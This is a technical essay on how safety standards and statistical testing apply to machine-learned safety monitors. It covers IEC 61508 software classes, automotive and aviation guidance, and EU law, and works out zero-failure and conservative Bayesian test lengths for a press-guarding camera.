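TR 5469 divides an AI system into a model, which holds what the system has learned, and an algorithm, which uses the model to draw conclusions from inputs. Like a software library, the algorithm has to be correct but contains little knowledge of the application, so developers can often assure it with the methods of IEC 61508.

Ladkin compares this with adaptive control. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight controls. The network adjusted the control commands so that a pilot could keep flying normally after some control surfaces failed. It was part of the controller, whose outputs move the aircraft. If the controller is the "algorithm", it contains most of the application knowledge and a wrong output can cause a crash, so nobody could assure it as if it were a library. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469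 does not give adequate guidance on adaptive controllers.

Part of the argument is weak. Ladkin calls the difference between a prediction and an actuator command irreconcilable, but concedes that TR 5469 mentions prediction only as an example of an output. A network that keeps learning in flight would be excluded anyway, because level A1 requires training to end before service. The objection is sound for a controller with fixed weights, which would not be excluded.

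The press monitor fits the division in TR 5469 better, since a fixed network holds what the system has learned and an ordinary program runs it. The division is still not as clean as TR 5469 suggests. A reviewer can quickly confirm that the program compares the network's score with the threshold correctly, but conventional methods will not show whether the threshold is right.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

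IEC's committee has since written the three classes into the scope section of the 2025 draft of IEC 61508 Part 1, under the name "software technology classes". The draft standard applies to Class I algorithms without further conditions, and to Class II algorithms only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows SILs for the hardware that runs algorithms of any class. A supplier with a Class III network could thus get a SIL for the computer in the camera, but Part 1 would provide no way to get one for the network.

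The 2025 draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear. One sentence in its scope applies the document to Class I and then lists Classes II and III without Part 1's conditions. Read literally, it would bring Class III software into the standard. This is probably a drafting error, because the wording is visibly incomplete and IEC intends Part 3 to be used only with Parts 1 and 2. The two drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes.

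IEC repeats in Part 1 of the 2025 draft that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. But it lets developers claim that a safety function achieves its target failure measure if they have met all the requirements. A supplier of a Class II press monitor who followed IEC 61508 and TS 22440 in full could therefore treat the target of 0.002 as met, possibly without having measured the PFD.

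For conventional software, the committee bases such claims on industry experience and judgement. This is weak evidence for a number, but engineers have used the prescribed techniques for decades. They have no comparable record with learned monitors. Whether the claim deserves any trust for Class II will therefore depend on TS 22440, above all on whether it requires developers to test the finished monitor on enough realistic demands.

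In the final draft of Part 1, which went to the November vote, IEC lists the clarification on AI among the main changes and again refers to the technology classes, so the committee has kept the general approach. The summary of changes does not repeat the separate conditions for Classes II and III. IEC does not list AI among the main changes to Part 3. It lists a new annex on "data driven systems", but this term traditionally means conventional software that engineers configure with tables of data, such as the track layout in a railway signalling system, so the annex may not cover trained networks.

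According to IEC, Part 7 has a revised annex on software that is "proven in use", with new wording and examples. This could matter for learned monitors because it concerns counting a record of past operation as evidence. The 61508 Association, an industry group, gives early 2027 as the third edition's expected publication date on its *Standards Development* page.

TS 22440 is at an earlier stage. It is a technical specification, so unlike a technical report it can contain requirements. The requirements will be in Part 1, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists their subjects as the properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures of AI in safety functions. The document is meant to be used alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI adds that it includes material specific to machine learning and some general considerations on security threats. Part 3 will consist of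 worked examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* records that the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft normally goes through further rounds of comment and voting, so IEC 61508 may appear before the document its Class II rules depend on. Until both are available, a supplier would have to agree on a substitute with the assessor.

### Road vehicles and aircraft

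Carmakers met the problem earlier, because automated driving depends on learned perception. ISO 26262, like IEC 61508, deals with malfunctions, but a car can hurt someone even when every part works as designed. In 2018 an experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. Ladkin recounts that the car's sensors had detected her, but the system repeatedly changed its classification of her in the five seconds before the collision.

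ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It mainly requires manufacturers to follow a process. They look for situations that the design cannot handle, improve the design or restrict its use, and then test for dangerous situations that nobody foresaw. They must also set and justify their own numerical criterion for acceptable risk, and derive from it how much testing is enough. The press owner's limit of one missed stop in 1,000 years would be such a criterion, and a monitor's inability to detect kneeling people would be a typical insufficiency under ISO 21448.

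ISO/PAS 8800 is a more specific document for learned components in cars. Its final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), covers the evidence developers need for an assurance argument about the safety of the whole system. ISO's contents list shows that the draft has a section on how to apply ISO 26262 when developing AI systems, so a carmaker cannot use the assurance argument to avoid the older requirements for hardware and conventional software.

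UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, goes furthest in this direction. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the argument has to address, but prescribes neither a test distance nor a maximum failure rate. It does require the manufacturer to track numerical indicators in service. For example, if the safety case assumes that the car misses at most one pedestrian in some number of encounters, the manufacturer has to define a measurement that would show if this assumption is wrong.

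The advantage over a fixed list of techniques is that a developer cannot pass by carrying out irrelevant checks. But the result depends heavily on the reviewer. A well-written argument for a PFD of 0.002 may rest on only 50 staged intrusions, and the reviewer will not learn from the standard that 50 is too few.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for machine learning that assists a human or works in a team with one. EASA asks for a process called learning assurance, which replaces the parts of DO-178C that depend on a readable program. Developers have to show how they specified and collected the data, how they trained the model, and that the model on the aircraft still behaves like the one they tested. EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the data used in development.

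Such a bound comes closer to a failure rate than anything in the software tables of IEC 61508, but it usually limits the average error per input. For Pai's sign detector, it would limit the share of missed images. That share may be no higher than the share of missed signs, or it may be thousands of times higher.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have jointly drafted a process standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It covers only models that finish training before they enter service, the same restriction TR 5469 places on levels A1 to C. The aircraft's safety assessment still sets the numerical limits, and the process standard governs the work on the model.

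### European law

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on the providers of some learned monitors. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, such as those on lifts, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Safety components in the management of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, are also high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep records and make human oversight possible.

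The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum. Providers must declare the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. A provider could declare that a person detector finds 99.5% of persons in single images, which would be useful to know but would not establish the PFD. European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards that will largely determine what "appropriate" means in law.

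These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU laws.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, also covers machines such as the press. It requires an outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The phrase clearly covers a monitor that keeps learning in the factory. If a monitor's weights never change after delivery, a manufacturer could argue that its behaviour no longer evolves, though a cautious manufacturer would involve an assessor anyway.

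A classifier that guards a language model performs a safety function in the everyday sense, but different legal rules apply because a chatbot is not a product like a lift. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, and to reduce serious risks. It does not require a failure rate for any individual safeguard.

### What a certificate can cover

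An assessor can already certify many parts of a camera system with a learned detector. For the press monitor with monthly proof tests, an assessor could certify that the hardware's PFD of about 0.0004 is good enough for SIL 2, and that the developers of the operating system and the C++ library used the techniques for a systematic capability of 2. Both findings would be correct even if the network failed to detect anyone who was kneeling.

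In the 2025 draft of Part 1, IEC notes that developers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, such as a component or a tool, but that this does not give the part a final SIL. The SIL applies to the complete function, which for the press runs from the camera through the network to the device that stops the motor. A supplier who advertises a "SIL 2 processor for AI" is making a claim about only one part of that function.

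The buyer of a certified monitor should therefore check whether the certificate names the trained model, with its version and threshold, or only the platform it runs on. If it names the model, the buyer should also check whether the assessor tested the finished monitor or only examined the development process. For the press, a useful certificate would state how many staged intrusions the assessor used to test the monitor, how the assessor chose them, how many the monitor missed, and which operational profile the result applies to.

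## How many tests does a claimed failure rate need?

Suppose the press monitor's certificate lists 50 staged intrusions and no missed detections. A monitor that misses one intrusion in 20 would still detect all 50 about one time in 13. The target is one miss in 500, so the assessor needs a much longer test and can calculate its length with elementary probability.

### A test without a miss

Let p be the probability that the monitor misses a demand. If the demands are independent and p is the same for each, the monitor catches all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants n to be so large that a monitor with a PFD of p or worse would rarely get through. If "rarely" means with probability at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence, then

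(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For the press, p = 0.002 and C = 0.95, which gives 1,496.4, or 1,497 demands in whole numbers. For other targets:

| PFD to be shown | Demands without a miss, 95% confidence | Demands without a miss, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 29 | 44 |
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |

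When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% column is therefore roughly 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule also works in reverse, so 50 demands without a miss support a PFD of about 3/50, or 6%. At 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

Some kinds of demand are much more common than others, but this does not affect the formula. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) explains why in reply to a reliability expert who thought otherwise. It describes an urn with one ball for each demand, white if the program handles the demand and black if it fails. More common kinds of demand have more balls, but the chance of drawing a black ball depends only on the share of balls that are black, whatever kinds of demand they represent.

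Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. Strictly, the formula only ensures that a monitor that misses the target would pass the test at most one time in 20. To calculate the probability that the monitor being tested meets the target, the assessor has to assume how plausible different probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) were before the test. If every PFD from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, the test lengths required under the two interpretations differ by one demand. Better prior evidence could shorten the test.

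A supplier's monitor can meet the requirement and still often fail this test. A monitor with a PFD of 0.001, half the maximum allowed for the press, has only a 22% chance of catching all 1,497 intrusions. To have a 95% chance of passing, a monitor would need a PFD of about 0.000034, or one miss in 29,000 demands.

### When the monitor misses one

An assessor can allow for a miss by planning a longer test. The probability of at most one miss in n demands is

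(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

and for p = 0.002 it falls to 5% at n = 2,371. If the plan allows two misses, n is 3,146. The longer tests are fairer to good monitors: one with a PFD of 0.001 passes the first plan 22% of the time, the second 31% and the third 39%.

The assessor has to choose the plan before testing starts. Someone who intends to stop at 1,497 tests, sees one miss and then continues to 2,371 has given the monitor two chances to pass. A monitor with a PFD of exactly 0.002 would pass this combined procedure 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is below 95%.

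The larger numbers also assume that nobody retrains the monitor after the miss, since a changed program needs a new count. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, report that assessors in some nuclear applications require a new count after any change, because a repair can introduce a new fault and nobody can put a limit on how much harm it does.

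### Rates that testing cannot show

For a system that works continuously, the probability of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate per hour. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, the system has to run for at least 3/λ hours without a failure. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in 10⁹ flight hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years.

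Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that the requirement is nevertheless sensible. Even at 10⁻⁹ an hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But it is hard to show that a given system meets the requirement.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center reached the same conclusion in the same year. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter. A system that met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

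They also rule out the popular shortcut of extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

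Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of lasting a further billion is about one in a million. They concede that the exact figures depend on how one represents ignorance mathematically, but no choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. They also considered evidence about how the developers built the software, and found that it helped too little.

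Butler and Finelli mention an exception. If a system receives one input a month and testing each one takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for their target. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. The press is closer to the exception because intrusions are rare. Waiting for 1,497 real ones would take about 3,000 years, but actors could stage that many within months.

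### Reactors and cars

The nuclear industry has used this kind of testing. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when temperature, pressure or some other measurement becomes dangerous, which happens less than once a year. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022), Littlewood and Strigini explain why these demands on the system can reasonably be modelled as independent trials. A demand that arrives a year after the last one is unlikely to depend on it, and engineers have good arguments that the probability of the system failing on a demand stays roughly constant.

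Their example is Sizewell B, a British power station whose main protection system runs on software. The software only had to achieve a PFD of 10⁻³, because the plant also has a hard-wired backup, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. By the table above, this takes 2,995 demands at 95% confidence or 4,603 at 99%. According to the 1997 guidelines, the testers needed an expensive simulator of the reactor, but licensing required it anyway, and the statistical part added little to the cost.

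The requirement for the station's whole protection system was much stricter, at 10⁻⁷. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that the figure for a later British reactor design, the UK EPR, was 10⁻⁹, although methods for checking such figures had not improved to match. They also say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical, correcting readers who credit them with a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴.

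In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2020) confirms that the British nuclear industry uses statistical testing for safety-critical systems. Bishop also quotes another software engineer, Martyn Thomas, who calculates that it takes about 200 days to show a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours at 99% confidence (the formula gives 192 days).

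Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, their makers would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. To measure the rate to within 20%, the makers would need 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate becomes that precise only after about 96 deaths.

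Commercial fleets have since become much larger than 100 cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Even with no deaths, this would only have supported a claim of fewer than 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. A person did die in January 2025, when a speeding car hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. If that death counts, although the Waymo did not cause it, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

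The fleet had already driven enough miles to measure more common events. Waymo reported about 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Waymo made this comparison itself and changed its software along the way, but the difference is too large to be chance. Kalra and Paddock were right about deaths, but a fleet can provide good evidence about injuries long before it can provide any about deaths.

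### Annex D and its critics

IEC 61508 covers this mathematics in Annex D of its seventh part, which gives advice and contains no requirements. Ladkin (2016), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, quotes the opening. The annex is for existing software with a record of use, and IEC considers the approach "particularly appropriate" for operating systems, library modules and compilers. Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor, two software safety specialists, reproduce its table in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). At 95% confidence, it asks for the following record without a failure:

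| SIL | Demands | Hours of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

The figures follow the rule of three, with p at the strict end of each SIL's band. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the lenient end, which gives 300 demands for SIL 2. The press's target falls between the two ends of the SIL 2 band. Three hundred staged intrusions without a miss would support a PFD of 0.01, which is just good enough for SIL 2 but five times the press's target.

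Littlewood and Strigini object that the table presents each claim as an interval, when a user only cares whether the PFD is low enough. The figures are correct as upper limits, so this is a fault of presentation. A more serious problem, which assessors have described to Ladkin, is that many developers just want to "put in the numbers" from their records and read off a SIL.

Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a client whose operating system has run for 100 million hours without a failure of the function in question. The lenient end of SIL 3 requires only 30 million hours. But an operating system retains information from one moment to the next, so the only plausible independent trial is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, including every input and its timing, and no two runs are alike. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the record is valid only if exactly the same inputs occur in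 future, and nobody could show that they will. Ladkin therefore calls IEC's recommendation for operating systems "woefully misleading".

They are right to reject the client's claim, but this last step goes too far. A sample can represent a population without containing every member, as in an opinion poll. No two intrusions at the press will produce the same images either, but 1,497 test intrusions are still good evidence if they come from the same population as the real ones. The client's difficulty is showing that past and future runs come from the same population.

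Their next example shows how much can depend on a small difference. Some software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its critical job. If the records contain no instance of the input that switches this mode on, but the new application occasionally produces it, the software will fail at a rate the records could not have predicted. In general, if a share ε of real demands belongs to a kind absent from the test, and the monitor misses all of them, then

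PFD = (1 − ε)p + ε,

where p is the PFD for the kinds tested. Suppose the press monitor has passed 2,995 staged intrusions, which supports p ≤ 0.001. To stay within 0.002, the assessor must also argue that at most one real intrusion in 1,000 is of an untested kind. So the two populations need not be identical, as Ladkin and Littlewood demand, but the difference has to be small compared with the target.

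Ladkin and Littlewood end with a list of conditions for using the formula. Applied to the press, the main ones are:

| Condition | What it means for the press monitor |
|---|---|
| Every demand finds the software in the same initial state | If the monitor tracks people from frame to frame, it must clear its memory between intrusions |
| The failure probability stays constant | Nobody changes the weights, the threshold or the camera during the test |
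| Test demands follow the operational profile | Fitters kneel as often in the test as they do in the plant |
| The testers notice every failure | If a gate switch stops the press first, they still check whether the camera would have |
| Nothing unrecorded affects the result | The monitor does not depend on, say, the lamps in the test hall |

The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. The developers of one piece of software assured assessors that it did not use satellite navigation. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

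Daniels and Tudor reject failure rates for software more broadly. In one of their examples, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs perfectly for 35,040 hours, and fails on 29 February 2020. In another, a program succeeds 65,535 times, then fails on the next execution because a counter overflows. Ladkin replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) that such examples violate the conditions for independent trials. Littlewood and Strigini call the date example a textbook mistake, because anyone testing a program that depends on the date must sample the dates on which it will run.

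These replies are sound, but the examples are still useful warnings. An assessor who stages every intrusion at the press in July will not learn how the monitor handles people in winter coats. Daniels and Tudor rely on nearly 30 years of good experience with software built to the aviation guideline. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is also a statistical argument, though one without numbers.

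The third edition revises Annex D, which covers software "proven in use". In its summary of the changes, IEC mentions neither a corrected table nor a list of conditions. Opinions on the annex have been divided for years. Ladkin reports in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a 2022 mailing-list message, that nearly everyone agrees the annex is not enough, but that people disagree widely about what more to say. A German committee that Ladkin set up in 2016 to work on the question broke up.

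### What is scarce for a learned monitor

Running a learned monitor on test data takes very little computing time. If each of 1,497 recorded intrusions lasts 20 seconds at ten frames a second, the test contains about 300,000 images, and a processor that handles 1,000 images a second finishes it in five minutes. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible for software in general. Doubts then shift to the test equipment and the oracle, the means of deciding whether each result was correct.

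Realistic demands take a long time to stage. If actors need 15 minutes to set up and perform each intrusion, 1,497 intrusions take 374 hours, or about ten working weeks. Footage of an empty press is far easier to get, but testers can only use it to measure the rate of false alarms.

Independent demands are also hard to obtain. Suppose 30 actors perform 50 intrusions each, and whether the monitor detects a person depends almost entirely on that person's build and clothing. The test then contains 1,500 intrusions but only about 30 independent demands, and 30 demands without a miss support a PFD of no better than 0.095, which is 48 times the target. For the intrusions to count as 1,500 independent demands, the assessor would have to vary people, clothes, postures and lighting about as much as they vary in real intrusions.

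Because reruns are so easy, developers may also be tempted to use the same recordings repeatedly. Suppose a supplier trains 20 versions of the monitor, each with a PFD of 0.002, and tests them all on the 1,497 recordings. If their misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will get through without a miss by luck. The supplier could then truthfully report that this version passed. An assessor should therefore withhold the recordings until the developers have settled on a single version.

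Testers can easily establish the correct answer for a staged intrusion, because they know the actor was inside the fence. For a classifier that guards a language model, experts may have to judge whether each reply would have helped someone build a weapon, and they may disagree. A company can run 1,497 dangerous requests in minutes, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to requests like those tested, and an attacker will look for different ones.

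### Which targets are within reach

If each staged intrusion takes 15 minutes, one team would need about a day to test for a PFD of 10⁻¹, two weeks for 10⁻² and 20 weeks for 10⁻³. Testing can therefore cover all of SIL 1 and SIL 2 for a function with rare demands, including the press at 0.002. SIL 3 begins at 10⁻³, the level of the Sizewell B software. The team would need nearly four years to test for the strict end of SIL 3, 10⁻⁴, and about 38 years for the strict end of SIL 4, 10⁻⁵.

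More teams would shorten the work, and sampling aimed at rare failures might reduce it, but the operational profile would remain a problem. For a PFD of 10⁻⁴, the assessor would have to know that fewer than one real intrusion in 10,000 is of an untested kind. A press with one intrusion every two years will never provide enough data to show that. Littlewood and Strigini likewise write in their guidelines that errors in the profile that hardly matter for a claim of 10⁻³ would undermine a claim of 10⁻⁶.

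Testing is worthwhile even when it cannot demonstrate the target failure rate. The guidelines describe a timing bug that delayed the first launch of the Space Shuttle and had a more than one in 100 chance of occurring on each mission. About 300 realistic trial runs would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, warns that standards are unlikely to require a measured failure rate because measuring one is impractical for some software. Where measurement is practical, as it is for the press, developers who only follow the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

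A failure rate is even harder to demonstrate for a monitor that has to act often. The person detector for the robot arm in Munich must have fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the upper limit for SIL 1 when demands are frequent. Showing this takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years for one arm. If people enter ten times an hour, that is 3 million entries, far too many to stage. A hundred identical installations running day and night would accumulate those hours in about four months, and the hours needed for SIL 2 in three and a half years. During that time, a light curtain could protect the workers, and someone would have to check the recordings to find every person the detector missed.

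## Can earlier evidence reduce the testing?

The test of 1,497 demands doesn't use any earlier evidence about the press monitor. The supplier may have sold similar monitors for years, or an earlier version may have worked well elsewhere. With Bayesian statistics, the assessor can use such evidence to state how plausible each possible PFD is before the test (the prior distribution), and then update that distribution with the test results.

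### Updating a belief about the PFD

A monitor with a PFD of x passes n independent demands with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. To apply Bayes' theorem, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each x by this factor and rescales the results to add up to 1. This shifts probability toward low values of x. The confidence that the PFD is at most 0.002 is then the total probability of the values at or below 0.002.

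The simplest prior treats every PFD from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n demands without a miss, the average PFD is then 1/(n + 2), a rule due to Laplace. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule to plan tests of self-driving cars. For 500 demands, the average is 0.00199, just under the press's target of 0.002, but the confidence that the PFD is at most 0.002 is only 63%. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives 84% confidence for the same demands.

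Statisticians use both priors when they have no particular knowledge, but neither describes what an assessor believes. Under the first, there is a 50% chance that the monitor misses more than half of all intruders, and nobody who believed that would hire actors to test it. An assessor could draw a more realistic curve, but would then have to justify its whole shape. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a complete prior usually includes assumptions that nobody can justify, and that these can decide the result when a test produces few or no failures. For example, an assessor may have reasons to be 90% sure that the PFD is at most 0.0002, but hardly any for saying how much of that 90% belongs near 0.0002 and how much near 0.00001.

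### The worst prior that fits

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, that avoids this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Infinitely many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the claim the least support.

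Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the press monitor's PFD is at most 0.0002, and the monitor then passes 500 demands. The 90% has to lie somewhere between 0 and 0.0002. It helps the claim least at 0.0002, because a monitor with a lower PFD would have been more likely to pass. The other 10% lies above 0.0002. Any part of it between 0.0002 and 0.002 would support the claim, so the worst prior has all of it above 0.002. It also has it only just above, since a much worse monitor would probably have missed one of the 500. The confidence that the PFD is at most 0.002 is then

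0.9(0.9998)⁵⁰⁰ / [0.9(0.9998)⁵⁰⁰ + 0.1(0.998)⁵⁰⁰] = 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037) ≈ 96%.

Zhao and colleagues proved that a two-point prior of this kind is always the worst one for such a belief, even if the test includes failures. The monitor needs only 415 demands to reach 95%, compared with 1,497 from testing alone. But this depends heavily on the 90%:

| Prior confidence that the PFD is at most 0.0002 | Confidence in 0.002 after 500 demands | Demands needed for 95% |
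|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 415 |
| 80% | 91% | 865 |
| 70% | 85% | 1,164 |
| 50% | 71% | 1,634 |
| 10% | 21% | 2,854 |

With a prior confidence below about 56%, the method requires more demands than the ordinary test. Someone who is 95% sure at the start needs no test. Even in the first row, most of the final confidence was there before testing began, and the 500 demands only reduced the doubt from 10% to 4%.

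Being 90% sure of a PFD of 0.0002 is also a bigger claim than it looks. To reach that confidence from testing alone, an assessor would need 11,512 demands without a miss, more than ten times the 1,082 demands that the belief saves.

The number of demands needed also depends on the distance between the two PFDs. If the assessor is 90% sure only of a PFD of 0.001, the monitor needs 747 demands, and if only of 0.0019, it needs 7,458. No amount of successful testing can give the assessor confidence in a PFD below 0.0002, because the worst prior assigns no probability to values below that.

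### An average or a bound

The worst prior changes with the question. In the simple case that Bishop and colleagues consider, an expert makes one claim about a failure probability and says how confident they are in it. If the press's assessor does this and nobody runs any tests, the worst prior has the remaining 10% at a PFD of 1. The probability that the monitor misses the next intruder could then be as high as

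0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1.

The assessor would have to be 99.82% sure of the 0.0002 figure to bring this average down to 0.002 by judgement alone. But testing quickly rules out very bad monitors, so the average is below 0.002 after 22 demands without a miss, even in the worst case.

Both 22 and 415 are correct. After 22 demands, the worst case is roughly a 4% chance that the monitor misses one intruder in 22, and otherwise a PFD of 0.0002. The owner of a single press might accept this risk, because the average PFD determines the expected number of missed stops. A supplier who sells the same model to 1,000 factories should worry about the 4%, because a model that misses one intruder in 22 would do so in all of them.

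Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve a general version of the averaging problem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor divides the possible PFDs into intervals and gives a probability for each. For any mixture of past successes and failures, the paper derives the lowest probability that the software will handle its next m demands. As in the press example, the worst prior puts all of each interval's probability at a single point.

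They compared this with the prior in which every PFD is equally plausible. An assessor with that prior needs 4,602 demands without a failure to claim a 99% chance of handling the next 46. A second assessor gives the same probabilities to three ranges of PFD (up to 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴) but assumes nothing about how probability is spread within each range, and needs 46,861. The tenfold saving therefore comes entirely from the first assessor's assumption about that spread, which was chosen for convenience.

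### What a failure does

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's calculation that self-driving cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, but one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. The calculation is the same as for the press and has the same weakness, because the 69 million miles only raise the first assessor's confidence in human-level safety from 90% to 95%.

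When deaths occur, the 90% prior can require more testing than the prior that treats every rate as equally plausible. In an example with 43 deaths and a target 20% better than human drivers, the 90% prior requires 79 billion miles and the other 6.4 billion. The calculation gives a finite answer only if it assumes a lower limit on the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre burst at high speed.

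The press example shows why the lower limit on PFD is necessary. If the assessor's 90% could include monitors that never miss, the worst prior puts all 90% on those monitors. A single miss then rules them out, and confidence falls to zero permanently. Suppose instead that the assessor can argue that no monitor of this kind has a PFD below 10⁻⁵, and that the monitor passes 500 demands and misses the next. Confidence drops from 96% to 11%, and the monitor needs 3,036 demands in total to reach 95%, more than the 2,371 in the ordinary plan that allows one miss. With a lower limit of 10⁻⁶ it needs 4,173, because a miss is even less likely from a monitor that good.

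Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a related problem in assessing a car's safety monitor that can fail by missed detections or by false alarms. If the assessor has a lower limit only on the combined rate of the two, a good monitor might produce only false alarms, so one missed detection permanently reduces confidence to zero. But if the log records a failure without its type, confidence can return to 95% after a finite number of further successes. An assessor could therefore get a more favourable result from a less detailed log. To avoid this, the assessor can do the calculation for each type the failure could have been and take the lowest result.

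### Tests that are not independent

All these figures assume that the results of different demands are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model an assessor who is unsure whether this is true. Besides the PFD, their model has a second unknown, the probability that a miss follows a miss. If results are independent, the two are equal. At the other extreme, the second probability is 1, and every demand has the same result as the first. A monitor with a PFD of 0.002 then passes the whole test with probability 0.998, whether the test has 500 demands or 5 million. Something close to this could happen if the monitor fails only under one kind of lamp and the test hall doesn't have it, or if the scoring program doesn't record misses.

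Suppose the assessor of the press is 90% sure of the PFD of 0.0002, as before, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the test results are positively correlated. The worst prior applies that 1% to a bad monitor in a test that only repeats its first result:

confidence = 0.9(0.9998)ⁿ / [0.9(0.9998)ⁿ + 0.09(0.998)ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.998].

| Demands without a miss | Tests certainly independent | 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
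| 500 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 2,000 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 92.4% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 18.3% |

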